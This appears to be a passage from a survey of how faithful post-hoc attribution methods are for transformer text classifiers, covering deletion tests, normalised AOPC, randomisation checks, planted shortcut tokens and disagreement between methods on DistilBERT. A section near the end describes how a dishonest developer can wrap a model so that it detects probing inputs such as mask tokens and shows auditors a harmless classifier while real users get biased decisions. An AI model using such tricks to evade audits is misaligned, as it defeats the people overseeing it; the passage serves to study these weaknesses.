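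One forward and one backward pass score both the input words and the network's internal components for one generated token. On question-answering passages with Llama-3.1-8B, this took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching, which reruns the model once for each component. The scores don't add up exactly to the logit, because the approximation of softmax inside attention loses some of the total. Jantsch and colleagues also acknowledge that explaining one logit misses suppression, where a word makes a token more probable by lowering the logits of competing tokens.

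Pramanik and colleagues are more concerned with flat slopes. Their method, HETA, scores the effect of input token *i* on the generated token *T* by combining three quantities:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(x_i\to x_T)=M_i\,\bigl(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i\bigr)$$

*M* is a version of attention rollout that follows only paths ending at the generated token and accounts for the size of the vectors that attention moves. *S* estimates curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the log-probability changes as the token's embedding changes. *I* measures how far the model's predicted distribution moves when a mask replaces the token, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Pramanik and colleagues set β and γ to 0.5.

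Curvature can detect influence at a point where the slope happens to be zero, but not on a plateau. In the earlier example that flattens out at 1, both the slope and the curvature are zero at *x* = 2, so only the masking term could detect the effect. The formula for *S* also covers only the curvature within one token's embedding, whereas the curvature in "not bad" lies entirely between the two words. If *f* were the log-probability, *S* would be zero for both words. Since none of the three quantities can be negative, HETA cannot show that a word counted against the generated token.

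Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA outperformed nine other methods. In one test, they joined a passage from a story to a science passage that answered a question, then subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the science passage. HETA scored 4.80 on the model GPT-J, and the next best method scored 3.60. But by the paper's definition, a method with no negative scores cannot exceed 1 on this measure, so the reported numbers must be on some other scale. HETA also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a masked run for every input token as well as the curvature estimates. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Pramanik and colleagues calculated curvature in only the last six layers.

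## How can an explanation be tested against the model's decision process?

Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare others against, because a model's numbers don't come with a description of the decision in words. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use proxy measures of faithfulness that rest on different assumptions, so conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

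Neither people's opinions of an explanation nor better decisions by its users can show that it is faithful to the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

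### Deleting the highest-scored words

If an attribution is right about which words mattered, deleting them should change the prediction, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into measures that are now widely used:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

Here *p* is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text *x*, and *r* is the rationale, the words that the explanation ranks highest. Suppose a model classes "a dull, lifeless film" as negative with probability 0.95, and the rationale is "dull" and "lifeless". If deleting those words lowers the probability to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If the model assigns a probability of 0.90 when given only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are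 better.

Both numbers depend on how many words the rationale contains. DeYoung and colleagues therefore averaged over several levels, taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They call the average AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve". For comprehensiveness it is

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\bigl[p(x)-p(x\setminus r_q)\bigr]$$

where *B* is the set of levels and *r*<sub>q</sub> is the top *q*% of tokens. For sufficiency, the model sees only *r*<sub>q</sub> instead of everything else.

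DeYoung and colleagues also gave the tokens random scores as a baseline. On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, LIME beat this baseline on both comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.058) and sufficiency (0.093 against 0.330, where lower is better). Attention weights were less reliable. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the words with the most attention lowered the probability by 0.583 on average, which was worse than keeping random words (0.487).

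Researchers don't all use these names the same way. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies both measures to generated text, but defines comprehensiveness as how much of the output remains after deleting the relevant sentences, so a lower value is better. Its range is limited there because a model can produce plausible text from memory even without those sentences.

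Deletion tests use only the order in which an explanation ranks the words. In the "not bad" example from the previous section, the full text scored 1, "bad" alone −2 and the empty text 0. Deleting "not" first lowers the score by 3, and deleting both words lowers it by 1, for an average drop of 2. When "bad" is deleted first, both drops are 1, so the average is 1. The version of LRP that ranked "bad" first therefore does worse on the test. The methods that ranked "not" first all get the same result, although some of them gave "bad" +1 and others −0.5.

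*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which is 1 in this example. Occlusion did well on the deletion test and LRP did badly, but LRP's scores of 0 and +1 pass this check and occlusion's scores of +3 and +1 fail it. Methods with the completeness property always pass, however they divide the credit.

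### Inputs unlike the training data

In deletion tests, as in occlusion, the prediction may change only because the altered text is unlike the training data. In an image experiment in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), blanking out random pixels at first lowered a classifier's score faster than blanking out the pixels an explanation had selected. Isolated missing pixels disturbed the network whether or not they carried information.

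Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection differently. They argue that, for one trained model, removing the words clearly caused the prediction to change, but the new prediction may reflect accidents of training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary, and an analyst then masks the word. The input is now a lone mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The output depends largely on the network's random initialization and the training settings, and so does any attribution calculated from it, although a reader would expect the attribution to reflect what the model learned from the data.

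The way a word is removed from the input measurably affects the model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and measured accuracy, assuming that it falls less when inputs are closer to the training data. Using mask tokens and blocking all attention to the removed positions worked best. With BERT on single-sentence reviews, zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended zero vectors as the baseline for integrated gradients.

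Lyu and colleagues describe one remedy, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which is to delete the top-ranked features from both the training and test data and train a new model. In the original experiments, image classifiers kept decent accuracy even with 90% of the input gone, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had caused much of the drop in earlier tests. But the retrained model is not the one the analyst set out to explain. If reviews that contain "dull" usually contain other complaints, the new model can learn from those and stay accurate even if the original relied on "dull" alone.

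Another remedy is to keep every word in place but shift its embedding slightly, which should change the output more for important words. Lyu and colleagues point out that some embeddings have many close neighbours and others few. A shift of the same size may leave one token near real words and move another to a region that matches no word.

Developers can also include masked texts in training, so that the test inputs are no longer unfamiliar. When Hase and colleagues did this, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average, but many explanations scored worse. On yes-or-no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs had made it easy to find deletions that pushed the probability towards 0 or 1.

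*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a specified set of changes to the input, and the model's training must have included changes of that kind. By this standard, a high deletion score cannot show that an attribution is faithful if the classifier was fine-tuned only on complete texts.

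### Why scores from different models are not comparable

Deletion scores depend on how a model uses its input, as well as on the quality of the explanation. Consider two models that each add up the weights of four words. Model A gives one word a weight of 1 and the others 0. Model B gives every word 0.25. Both give the full text a score of 1, and because both are simple sums, the weights are exact attributions. An analyst deletes the top word, then the top two, and so on:

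| Words deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 |

Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but A's gets a much better score because A relies on a single word.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) studied this version of AOPC in *Normalized AOPC*. It deletes one word at a time until none remain, and their version of sufficiency deletes the lowest-ranked words first. They found that interactions between words also affect the highest score a ranking can reach. One of their toy models needs only one word from each of two pairs, so deleting a single word changes nothing, and no ranking can reach a comprehensiveness above 0.6. For a model with the same weights that needs both words of each pair, the maximum is 0.925.

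Trained networks differ just as much. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues tried every order of deletion. The highest achievable average comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a classifier based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and around 0.8 for one based on BERT itself. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT one.

Their remedy rescales each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could give for that model and text:

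$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Model A's limits are 0.25 and 1, so its exact attribution gets a normalised comprehensiveness of 1. Model B's limits are both 0.625, so the formula divides zero by zero. The test can't measure the quality of a ranking when every word matters equally, because no ranking is better than another.

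Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is feasible only for very short texts. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a beam search, which builds the orders word by word and keeps only the most promising few at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but they had to keep 1,000 for news-topic classifiers. With five, the search took about ten minutes for BERT on a 512-token text, using a powerful graphics processor.

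Across eight attribution methods and twelve classifiers, two of them based on DistilBERT, the correction hardly changed the ranking of the methods within a model. The rank correlation between raw and corrected scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The ranking of the models changed much more in several cases. For sufficiency, the correlation was 0.43 on single-sentence reviews and 0.47 on Yelp, and for comprehensiveness on news topics it was 0.25. Raw scores can therefore help an analyst choose a method for one model, but they can't show which of two models has the more faithful explanations.

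Comparing BERT with DistilBERT, or a black box with a model that has built-in explanations, means comparing across models. Edin and colleagues counted eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores this way, including the one by Hase and colleagues. The lower scores after training on masked texts may therefore partly reflect a lower maximum achievable score. Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the words with the best comprehensiveness. On the yes-or-no questions, the score this search reached fell from 0.73 to 0.48, as expected if the maximum had fallen.

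Normalisation doesn't remove every difference between models. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa one, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the simplifying assumptions behind attribution methods fit some models better than others, but they haven't tested this. Normalisation also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they replaced deleted words with an end-of-text marker. They suspect that these markers in the middle of a sentence changed the output even when the deleted words were unimportant.

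### Which deletion measure to use

Deletion measures can contradict one another on a single model. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared four explanations of why a classifier rated "a cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. LIME's explanation ranked first on one measure and last on another, sufficiency.

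To choose between measures, they calculated each one's diagnosticity, the percentage of pairs in which it rated an explanation from an established method above random scores for the same text. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Measure | What it records | Diagnosticity on BERT | Average model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in probability without the top words | 76.7% | 5 |
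| Sufficiency | Drop in probability with only the top words | 73.6% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Whether more important words add more probability | 73.3% | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of words to delete before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 39 |
| Correlation | Match between each word's score and the effect of deleting it | 66.9% | 87 |
| Most informative token | Whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 1 |

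The last measure did so badly because deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so the two explanations usually tie. Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have high diagnosticity and need few runs. Even so, in almost a quarter of the pairs, the established method did not get the better comprehensiveness score.

The study assumes that LIME, occlusion and gradient methods are more faithful than random scores. This is reasonable, but a measure could pass without distinguishing a good method from a mediocre one. LIME and occlusion also work by deleting words, which gives deletion measures an advantage. Lyu and colleagues regard this circularity as the most fundamental problem with deletion tests, which use one kind of explanation, based on deletion, as the truth. If comprehensiveness were the definition of faithfulness, the best explanation could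 be found by searching for high comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues built such a search, and it beat LIME by up to 0.21.

Comparisons with random scores can also mislead when a test removes different amounts of text for different methods. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this flaw in a "soft" deletion test for text generators. The test keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's score (between 0 and 1) and otherwise replaces it with zeros, so methods that give higher scores keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores got the better sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.089 (higher is better in this version).

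Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score *s* to a power α, chosen so that the average over the *m* words equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Scores of 0.81 and 0.01, for example, average 0.41. With α = ½ they become 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The order stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

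After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models in the main experiment, Llama and Mistral, but their comprehensiveness still matched or beat that of three other methods on each model. On single-sentence reviews with Llama, most methods had better sufficiency than random scores only when roughly 50% to 65% of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods rank the wrong words highest. Their own attribution method had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them it led the next method by only 0.003. The corrected test still replaces embeddings with zeros, so its inputs remain unlike ordinary text.

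### Randomising the model

Some tests don't use deletion. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of whether explanations depend on what the model has learned, in which researchers replace the trained weights with random ones and compare the explanations before and after. For a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights give a new explanation. In a deep network, researchers can randomise the layers cumulatively or one at a time. In a related test, they train a second model on shuffled labels and compare its explanations with the original's.

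Some methods that had done well on other measures failed the randomisation test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of guided backpropagation, an image method that discards negative signals on the way back from the output. Its heat maps were largely independent of the model's parameters and training data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every image method that left the gradients unmodified responded to the randomisation.

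But the test's result can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the right object for the trained models and gave visibly different maps for a random model. A failure may therefore come from the images as well as the method. A pass is even weaker evidence, because a program that gave every word a new random score would also pass.

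### Spliced texts

Researchers can come closer to knowing what a correct explanation should show by controlling where the evidence lies. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) does this with a pointing game, which joins passages from different documents into one text and runs the classifier on it. An explanation scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from a document of the predicted class. Pramanik and colleagues similarly joined a story to a science passage.

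Results vary widely with the type of network. On posts from internet newsgroups, a gradient method had a hit rate of 79% for a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words, but 25% for an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time.

A high hit rate shows that a method can find the right passage for a class, but not that it found the right words, since only the top word counts and any word in the passage is a hit. The test also assumes that the classifier took its evidence from the passage with the matching label. If a stray word in another passage decided the prediction, an explanation that correctly pointed to that word would count as a miss.

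### Planted shortcuts

A stricter design gives the model a reason that the researchers already know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented tokens to some of the training texts and set the labels of those texts to match the tokens. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second token is also present.
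- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger, and the rest of the data stayed real. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single token would not be enough to predict the label.

Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcut. On new texts that all contained it, the BERT models reached at least 99.7% accuracy. Models trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. A faithful explanation method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one for one-token shortcuts and the top two for the others.

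The table shows the lowest and highest precision over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Of the gradient methods in the first two rows, one uses the length of a token's gradient vector and the other uses the average of the vector's entries. Neither multiplies the gradient by the embedding.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |
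| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients from mask tokens (BERT) or unknown-word tokens (LSTM) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The simplest method was the most reliable for BERT, but a small change in how it reduced the gradient to one number made it unreliable. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the average, found single-token shortcuts only 12–13% of the time. For BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did no better than gradient times input, despite its theoretical advantages. A method that succeeded on an easy shortcut could still fail on a harder one. With the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to 0.35 on one two-token shortcut.

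This is better evidence than a deletion score because the researchers know which tokens decided the label. But it covers only decisions that one or two tokens settle. Most reviews contain many weaker clues, and a method that finds a planted token may still misjudge how a model weighs the weaker ones. The length of a gradient also has no sign, so the winning method can't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. The test doesn't penalise this, because it checks only which tokens rank highest.

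Bastings and colleagues trained one copy of each model and tested only English texts with two possible labels. They caution that results may differ for networks of another size or depth, so the gradient's length may not work as well on DistilBERT as it did on BERT, which has twice as many layers.

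## How faithful are post-hoc explanations of distilled transformers?

Researchers often test explanation methods on DistilBERT because it takes less compute to run than BERT. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) gave that reason in *Order in the Court*. Few researchers have studied how distillation affects explanations, a question that *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (2025) describes as neglected. Most evidence on distilled models therefore comes from studies with other aims. Some methods do clearly better than others on DistilBERT, but none of these studies built a known reason for the model's decisions into it and tested whether the methods found that reason. There is no direct evidence that any method describes DistilBERT's decisions accurately.

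### Deletion tests

Han, Lee and Lee (2025) report deletion scores for six explanation methods on DistilBERT in *Contrast-CAT*. They deleted the top-ranked 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They repeated the test starting with the lowest-ranked tokens. The table shows the area under each curve for single-sentence reviews (SST-2) and full-length reviews (IMDb). Higher scores are better in the first test, and lower scores are better in the second.

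| Method | SST-2, top first | SST-2, bottom first | IMDb, top first | IMDb, bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.363 | 0.283 | 0.172 | 0.121 |
| Attention rollout | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.231 | 0.090 |
| TIS | 0.394 | 0.315 | 0.428 | 0.089 |
| CAT | 0.469 | 0.248 | 0.625 | 0.028 |
| AttCAT | 0.480 | 0.234 | 0.638 | 0.016 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.685 | 0.142 | 0.752 | 0.015 |

TIS runs the model on selected subsets of the tokens. CAT multiplies each token's internal vectors by their gradients, and AttCAT also weights the result by attention.

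On single sentences, attention rollout did no better than chance. The drops from the two ends of its ranking were 0.322 and 0.328, and a random ranking would also give about the same drop from either end. On longer reviews, rollout was somewhat informative, but much less so than the methods that use gradients.

Contrast-CAT, the researchers' own method, had the best scores in the table. It compares the text with a reference text that the model confidently puts in another class:

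$$I_R(x)_i=\sum_{\ell}\hat{\alpha}_i^{\ell}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_i^{\ell}}\odot\bigl(A_i^{\ell}-R_i^{\ell}\bigr)\right)_j$$

Here *A* is the vector for token *i* at layer ℓ, *R* is the matching vector from the reference text, and α̂ is the average attention to the token. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and the inner sum adds up the results. The formula resembles gradient times input, with a real text as the baseline instead of zeros.

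Contrast-CAT produces one set of token scores for each of 30 reference texts. It then deletes the top tokens of each set one by one and keeps only the sets whose average drop in probability is at least one standard deviation above the mean. This filter is nearly the same as the test later used to evaluate the explanations. On BERT, removing the filter lowered the average score over four review datasets from 0.696 to 0.556. The best competing method averaged 0.534, so most of Contrast-CAT's lead came from the filter. The filter makes the high scores weaker evidence of faithfulness, although it doesn't make the explanations wrong.

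Han and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP on DistilBERT. *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, 2026) compared SHAP with last-layer attention on DistilBERT and three related models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Firmawan and Darnoto fine-tuned each model separately on IMDb reviews and on Twitter posts that people had labelled as hate speech or not, then masked the one, three or five highest-ranked tokens in 200 test texts from each dataset. With five tokens masked, DistilBERT's confidence in its prediction changed by 38.5 percentage points for SHAP and 26.1 for attention on reviews, and by 30.2 and 19.7 on posts. SHAP also beat attention on the other three models.

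That result fits the other evidence, but the study supports little beyond it. It has no comparison with random scores. Five tokens make up about 2% of an average review and 24% of an average post, so the scores for reviews and posts aren't comparable. Only 5.8% of the posts are hate speech, so a program that always answered "not hate speech" would be right 94.2% of the time, more often than any of the four models. The study also reports that DistilBERT had 85.1% accuracy on the posts and a macro F1, which weights both classes equally, of 83.4%, but with that accuracy and so little hate speech, macro F1 could not exceed about 68%.

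Firmawan and Darnoto also tested whether explanations stay consistent between the two domains, using 50 neutral sentences such as "This situation seems difficult to understand." For DistilBERT, they report a consistency of 0.64 for SHAP and 0.47 for attention, the highest values among the four models. But they define consistency as the correlation between the SHAP and attention rankings. That gives one number for the pair, so it is unclear what the two separate values measure.

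### Explanations judged by eye

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares integrated gradients, attention rollout and SHAP on a DistilBERT classifier for SST-2. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout often highlighted punctuation and the special token at the start of the text. SHAP's scores were noisy and changed with its settings. Kancharla concluded that integrated gradients were the most faithful and most stable of the three.

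Kancharla defined faithfulness as how closely the highlighted tokens match features that "plausibly influence" the prediction, and judged this by looking at the highlights, a method that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The finding about stability is also weaker than it seems. Integrated gradients involve no random sampling, so they give the same scores every time for the same text, model and settings, while Kernel SHAP's scores vary with the sample. Kancharla also had to reshape the model's inputs to make SHAP run, which may have added to the noise. The poor rating of rollout is better supported, because rollout also did poorly on Han and colleagues' deletion tests for the same task.

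### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar and colleagues (2021) tested whether classifiers that give the same answers also have matching explanations. They used BERT, RoBERTa and their distilled versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, and trained each classifier twice on each of four datasets: financial headlines, SST-2, IMDb and short biographies. Both runs started from the same pretrained transformer, but the small classification network on top, known as the head, started with different random weights. The two DistilBERT classifiers agreed on 90% to 97% of their predictions, depending on the dataset.

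For texts where the two predictions matched, Zafar and colleagues compared the top-ranked 25% of tokens. Their score is the number of tokens in both selections as a percentage of the number in either, so 100 means identical selections and 0 means no overlap. If each selection has four tokens and three are shared, the score is 60. They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose head they replaced with random numbers. The table averages their results over the four datasets. SmoothGrad, one of the methods, averages the gradient over several slightly altered copies of the input.

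| Method | BERT, two training runs | DistilBERT, two training runs | BERT, trained and random head | DistilBERT, trained and random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 69 | 77 | 67 | 72 |
| SmoothGrad | 63 | 74 | 58 | 65 |
| Integrated gradients | 53 | 74 | 42 | 58 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 70 | 24 | 20 |

Zafar and colleagues concluded that the methods do not give robust explanations, because they marked different words as important for two nearly equivalent classifiers. But the classifiers may have relied on different words. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", one classifier may rely mostly on "dreadful" and the other on "awful", and both will classify the review as negative. Faithful explanations of the two should then differ. Zafar and colleagues name such redundancy as a possible cause of the differences.

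Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, had already pointed out that similar predictions can come from different reasoning. They therefore compared models by their internal activations and asked whether explanations differed more where the activations did, but they didn't test a distilled model. In Zafar and colleagues' study, the plain gradient and integrated gradients contain no random step, so different scores must come from differences between the networks. SmoothGrad and Kernel SHAP use random samples, which could account for part of the variation in their scores.

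The gradient methods appear to do worse in the random-head comparison. On DistilBERT, the words selected by the gradient's length overlapped almost as much with a random head (72) as with two trained heads (77). Yet this method also found planted shortcuts in BERT most reliably. The overlap probably stayed high because Zafar and colleagues randomised only the head, which still received output from a transformer trained to respond to certain words. Kernel SHAP's overlap fell to 20, so it clearly depends on the head as well.

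Zafar and colleagues also found that SHAP beat random scores in deletion tests on classifiers with a random head, and they treat this as a warning about the tests. But a random head still computes a definite function of its input, which an explanation can describe correctly. A good deletion score is evidence that the explanation does so, even if the model is useless.

### Disagreement between methods

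Neely and colleagues applied several explanation methods to the same DistilBERT classifiers and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of tokens in a text two methods rank in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The study used 500 texts from each of five datasets, covering sentiment, entailment and duplicate questions.

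On DistilBERT, the average τ between pairs of methods was 0.109 across LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP, leaving out comparisons between a SHAP version and the method it builds on. This means two methods put a pair of tokens in the same order about 55% of the time. On a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions, the average was 0.428, or about 71%. The contrast was greatest on SST-2, where the τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.868 on the BiLSTM and 0.050 on DistilBERT.

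These numbers don't show that any of the methods is wrong. Neely and colleagues argue that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. Most words in a review also matter very little, so their order in the ranking can vary without changing the explanation much. Still, an analyst who uses only one method on DistilBERT should expect another to give a substantially different ranking. Neely and colleagues didn't test BERT, so the low agreement may be typical of transformers in general rather than a result of distillation.

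### The dispute over attention as explanation

Agreement between explanation methods became a common test of faithfulness because of a dispute about attention. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that a BiLSTM's attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient and occlusion scores, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. It concluded that attention weights don't reliably show why a model made a prediction.

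Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time, without showing that a trained model would ever produce such weights. They also proposed first checking whether attention matters for the task, by giving every token equal weight. If accuracy hardly changes, the task is a poor test of attention as an explanation.

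Neely and colleagues ran that check on both kinds of network. For the BiLSTM, equal weights changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. For DistilBERT, the effect depended on the task:

| Task | DistilBERT, normal attention | DistilBERT, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MNLI) | 77.9% | 59.9% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 87.1% | 77.0% |
| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 88.8% | 83.2% |
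| Single-sentence reviews (SST-2) | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| Full-length reviews (IMDb) | 89.0% | 87.9% |

DistilBERT needs selective attention to compare two sentences but can classify reviews almost as well without it. Sentiment, the task researchers use most often, is therefore a weak test of whether attention can explain DistilBERT. An ordinary DistilBERT may still use its attention weights when it classifies reviews.

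The low correlations Jain and Wallace reported are weaker evidence against attention if the other methods also disagree with one another. On DistilBERT, attention rollout had an average τ of 0.166 with the attribution methods, higher than those methods' average with one another. In a longer version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely and colleagues urged researchers to stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods. They suggested asking people whether explanations match human intuition for the task. That would again measure plausibility, whereas their 2021 paper had recommended diagnostic tests of the methods.

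Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned the purpose of the dispute and argued that analysts who want to know which input words mattered should use methods designed for that, not attention. The deletion results on DistilBERT support this advice for sentiment.

By contrast, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports a distillation experiment that inserted attributions for a teacher model's translations into a student's attention, on the assumption that more faithful attributions would help the student copy the teacher better. The teacher's attention weights were among the two most helpful kinds. They raised the match between the student's and teacher's translations by 20 to 30 points of BLEU, which measures overlapping wording on a scale of 0 to 100. Integrated gradients and plain gradients helped less. But attention-based scores are well suited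 to being put back into attention, so the test may favour them for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

### Small word changes and deliberate attacks

In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether small changes to a text could greatly change its explanation. Their program replaced words with near-synonyms, kept only versions with the same predicted class, and chose the one whose explanation differed most from the original's. They tested integrated gradients and LIME on DistilBERT, RoBERTa and a BERT model they trained to resist altered texts. The rank correlation between the old and new explanations dropped by over 20% when the program changed fewer than 10% of the words.

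In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a sometimes exasperating film". The classifier's confidence that the review was negative fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, but the explanation changed considerably. Two more replacements produced "a occasionally exasperating flick" and lowered the confidence to 0.57. The classifier still gave the same answer, but it was clearly processing the text differently, so a faithful explanation should have changed too. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the fragility may come from either the model or the explanation method. With LIME, a search for the largest change in the explanation will also pick up some random sampling error.

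Besides changing a few words, a dishonest developer can build a system that misleads explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited the fact that both methods test a model on altered inputs that often look unlike real data. Their system detected which inputs looked realistic, then sent those to a biased classifier and the rest to a harmless one. Real people therefore got biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly tested the harmless classifier. In one demonstration, the system judged criminal defendants by race, but LIME identified an irrelevant feature as the main reason.

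Slack and colleagues used tabular data, but the same trick would be easy with text. A developer could wrap DistilBERT in a program that uses a different classifier whenever the input contains a mask token. An explanation method that used mask tokens would then describe that classifier instead of DistilBERT. Methods that use gradients on the original text would avoid this problem, but Sinha and colleagues cite work in which researchers added a second model to falsify gradients as well.

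These attacks require someone to build a deceptive model, so they don't show that explanations of an ordinary DistilBERT are false. They matter most when the developer has a reason to hide something and an outside auditor can see only inputs and outputs. An auditor who can inspect the whole system could find the detector.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) made a more general argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that also applies to models that aren't designed to mislead. They considered methods that have the completeness property and are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a sufficiently varied class of models, using such scores to predict how a model will respond when an input changes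 can be no better than random guessing.

Two functions of one input show why:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=4x-3x^2$$

The functions *f* and *g* both equal 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the actual input *x* = 1. Any method that satisfies completeness must therefore give the input a score of 1 for both functions. But raising *x* slightly above 1 increases *f*, whose slope there is 1, and decreases *g*, whose slope there is −2. An analyst who sees only the score can't tell whether raising *x* will increase or decrease the output.

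The theorems depend on three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Plain gradients and occlusion generally aren't complete, so the theorems don't cover them.
- The analyst knows too little about the model to rule out functions like *g*. Someone who knew that the model was a straight line could predict its response from the score.
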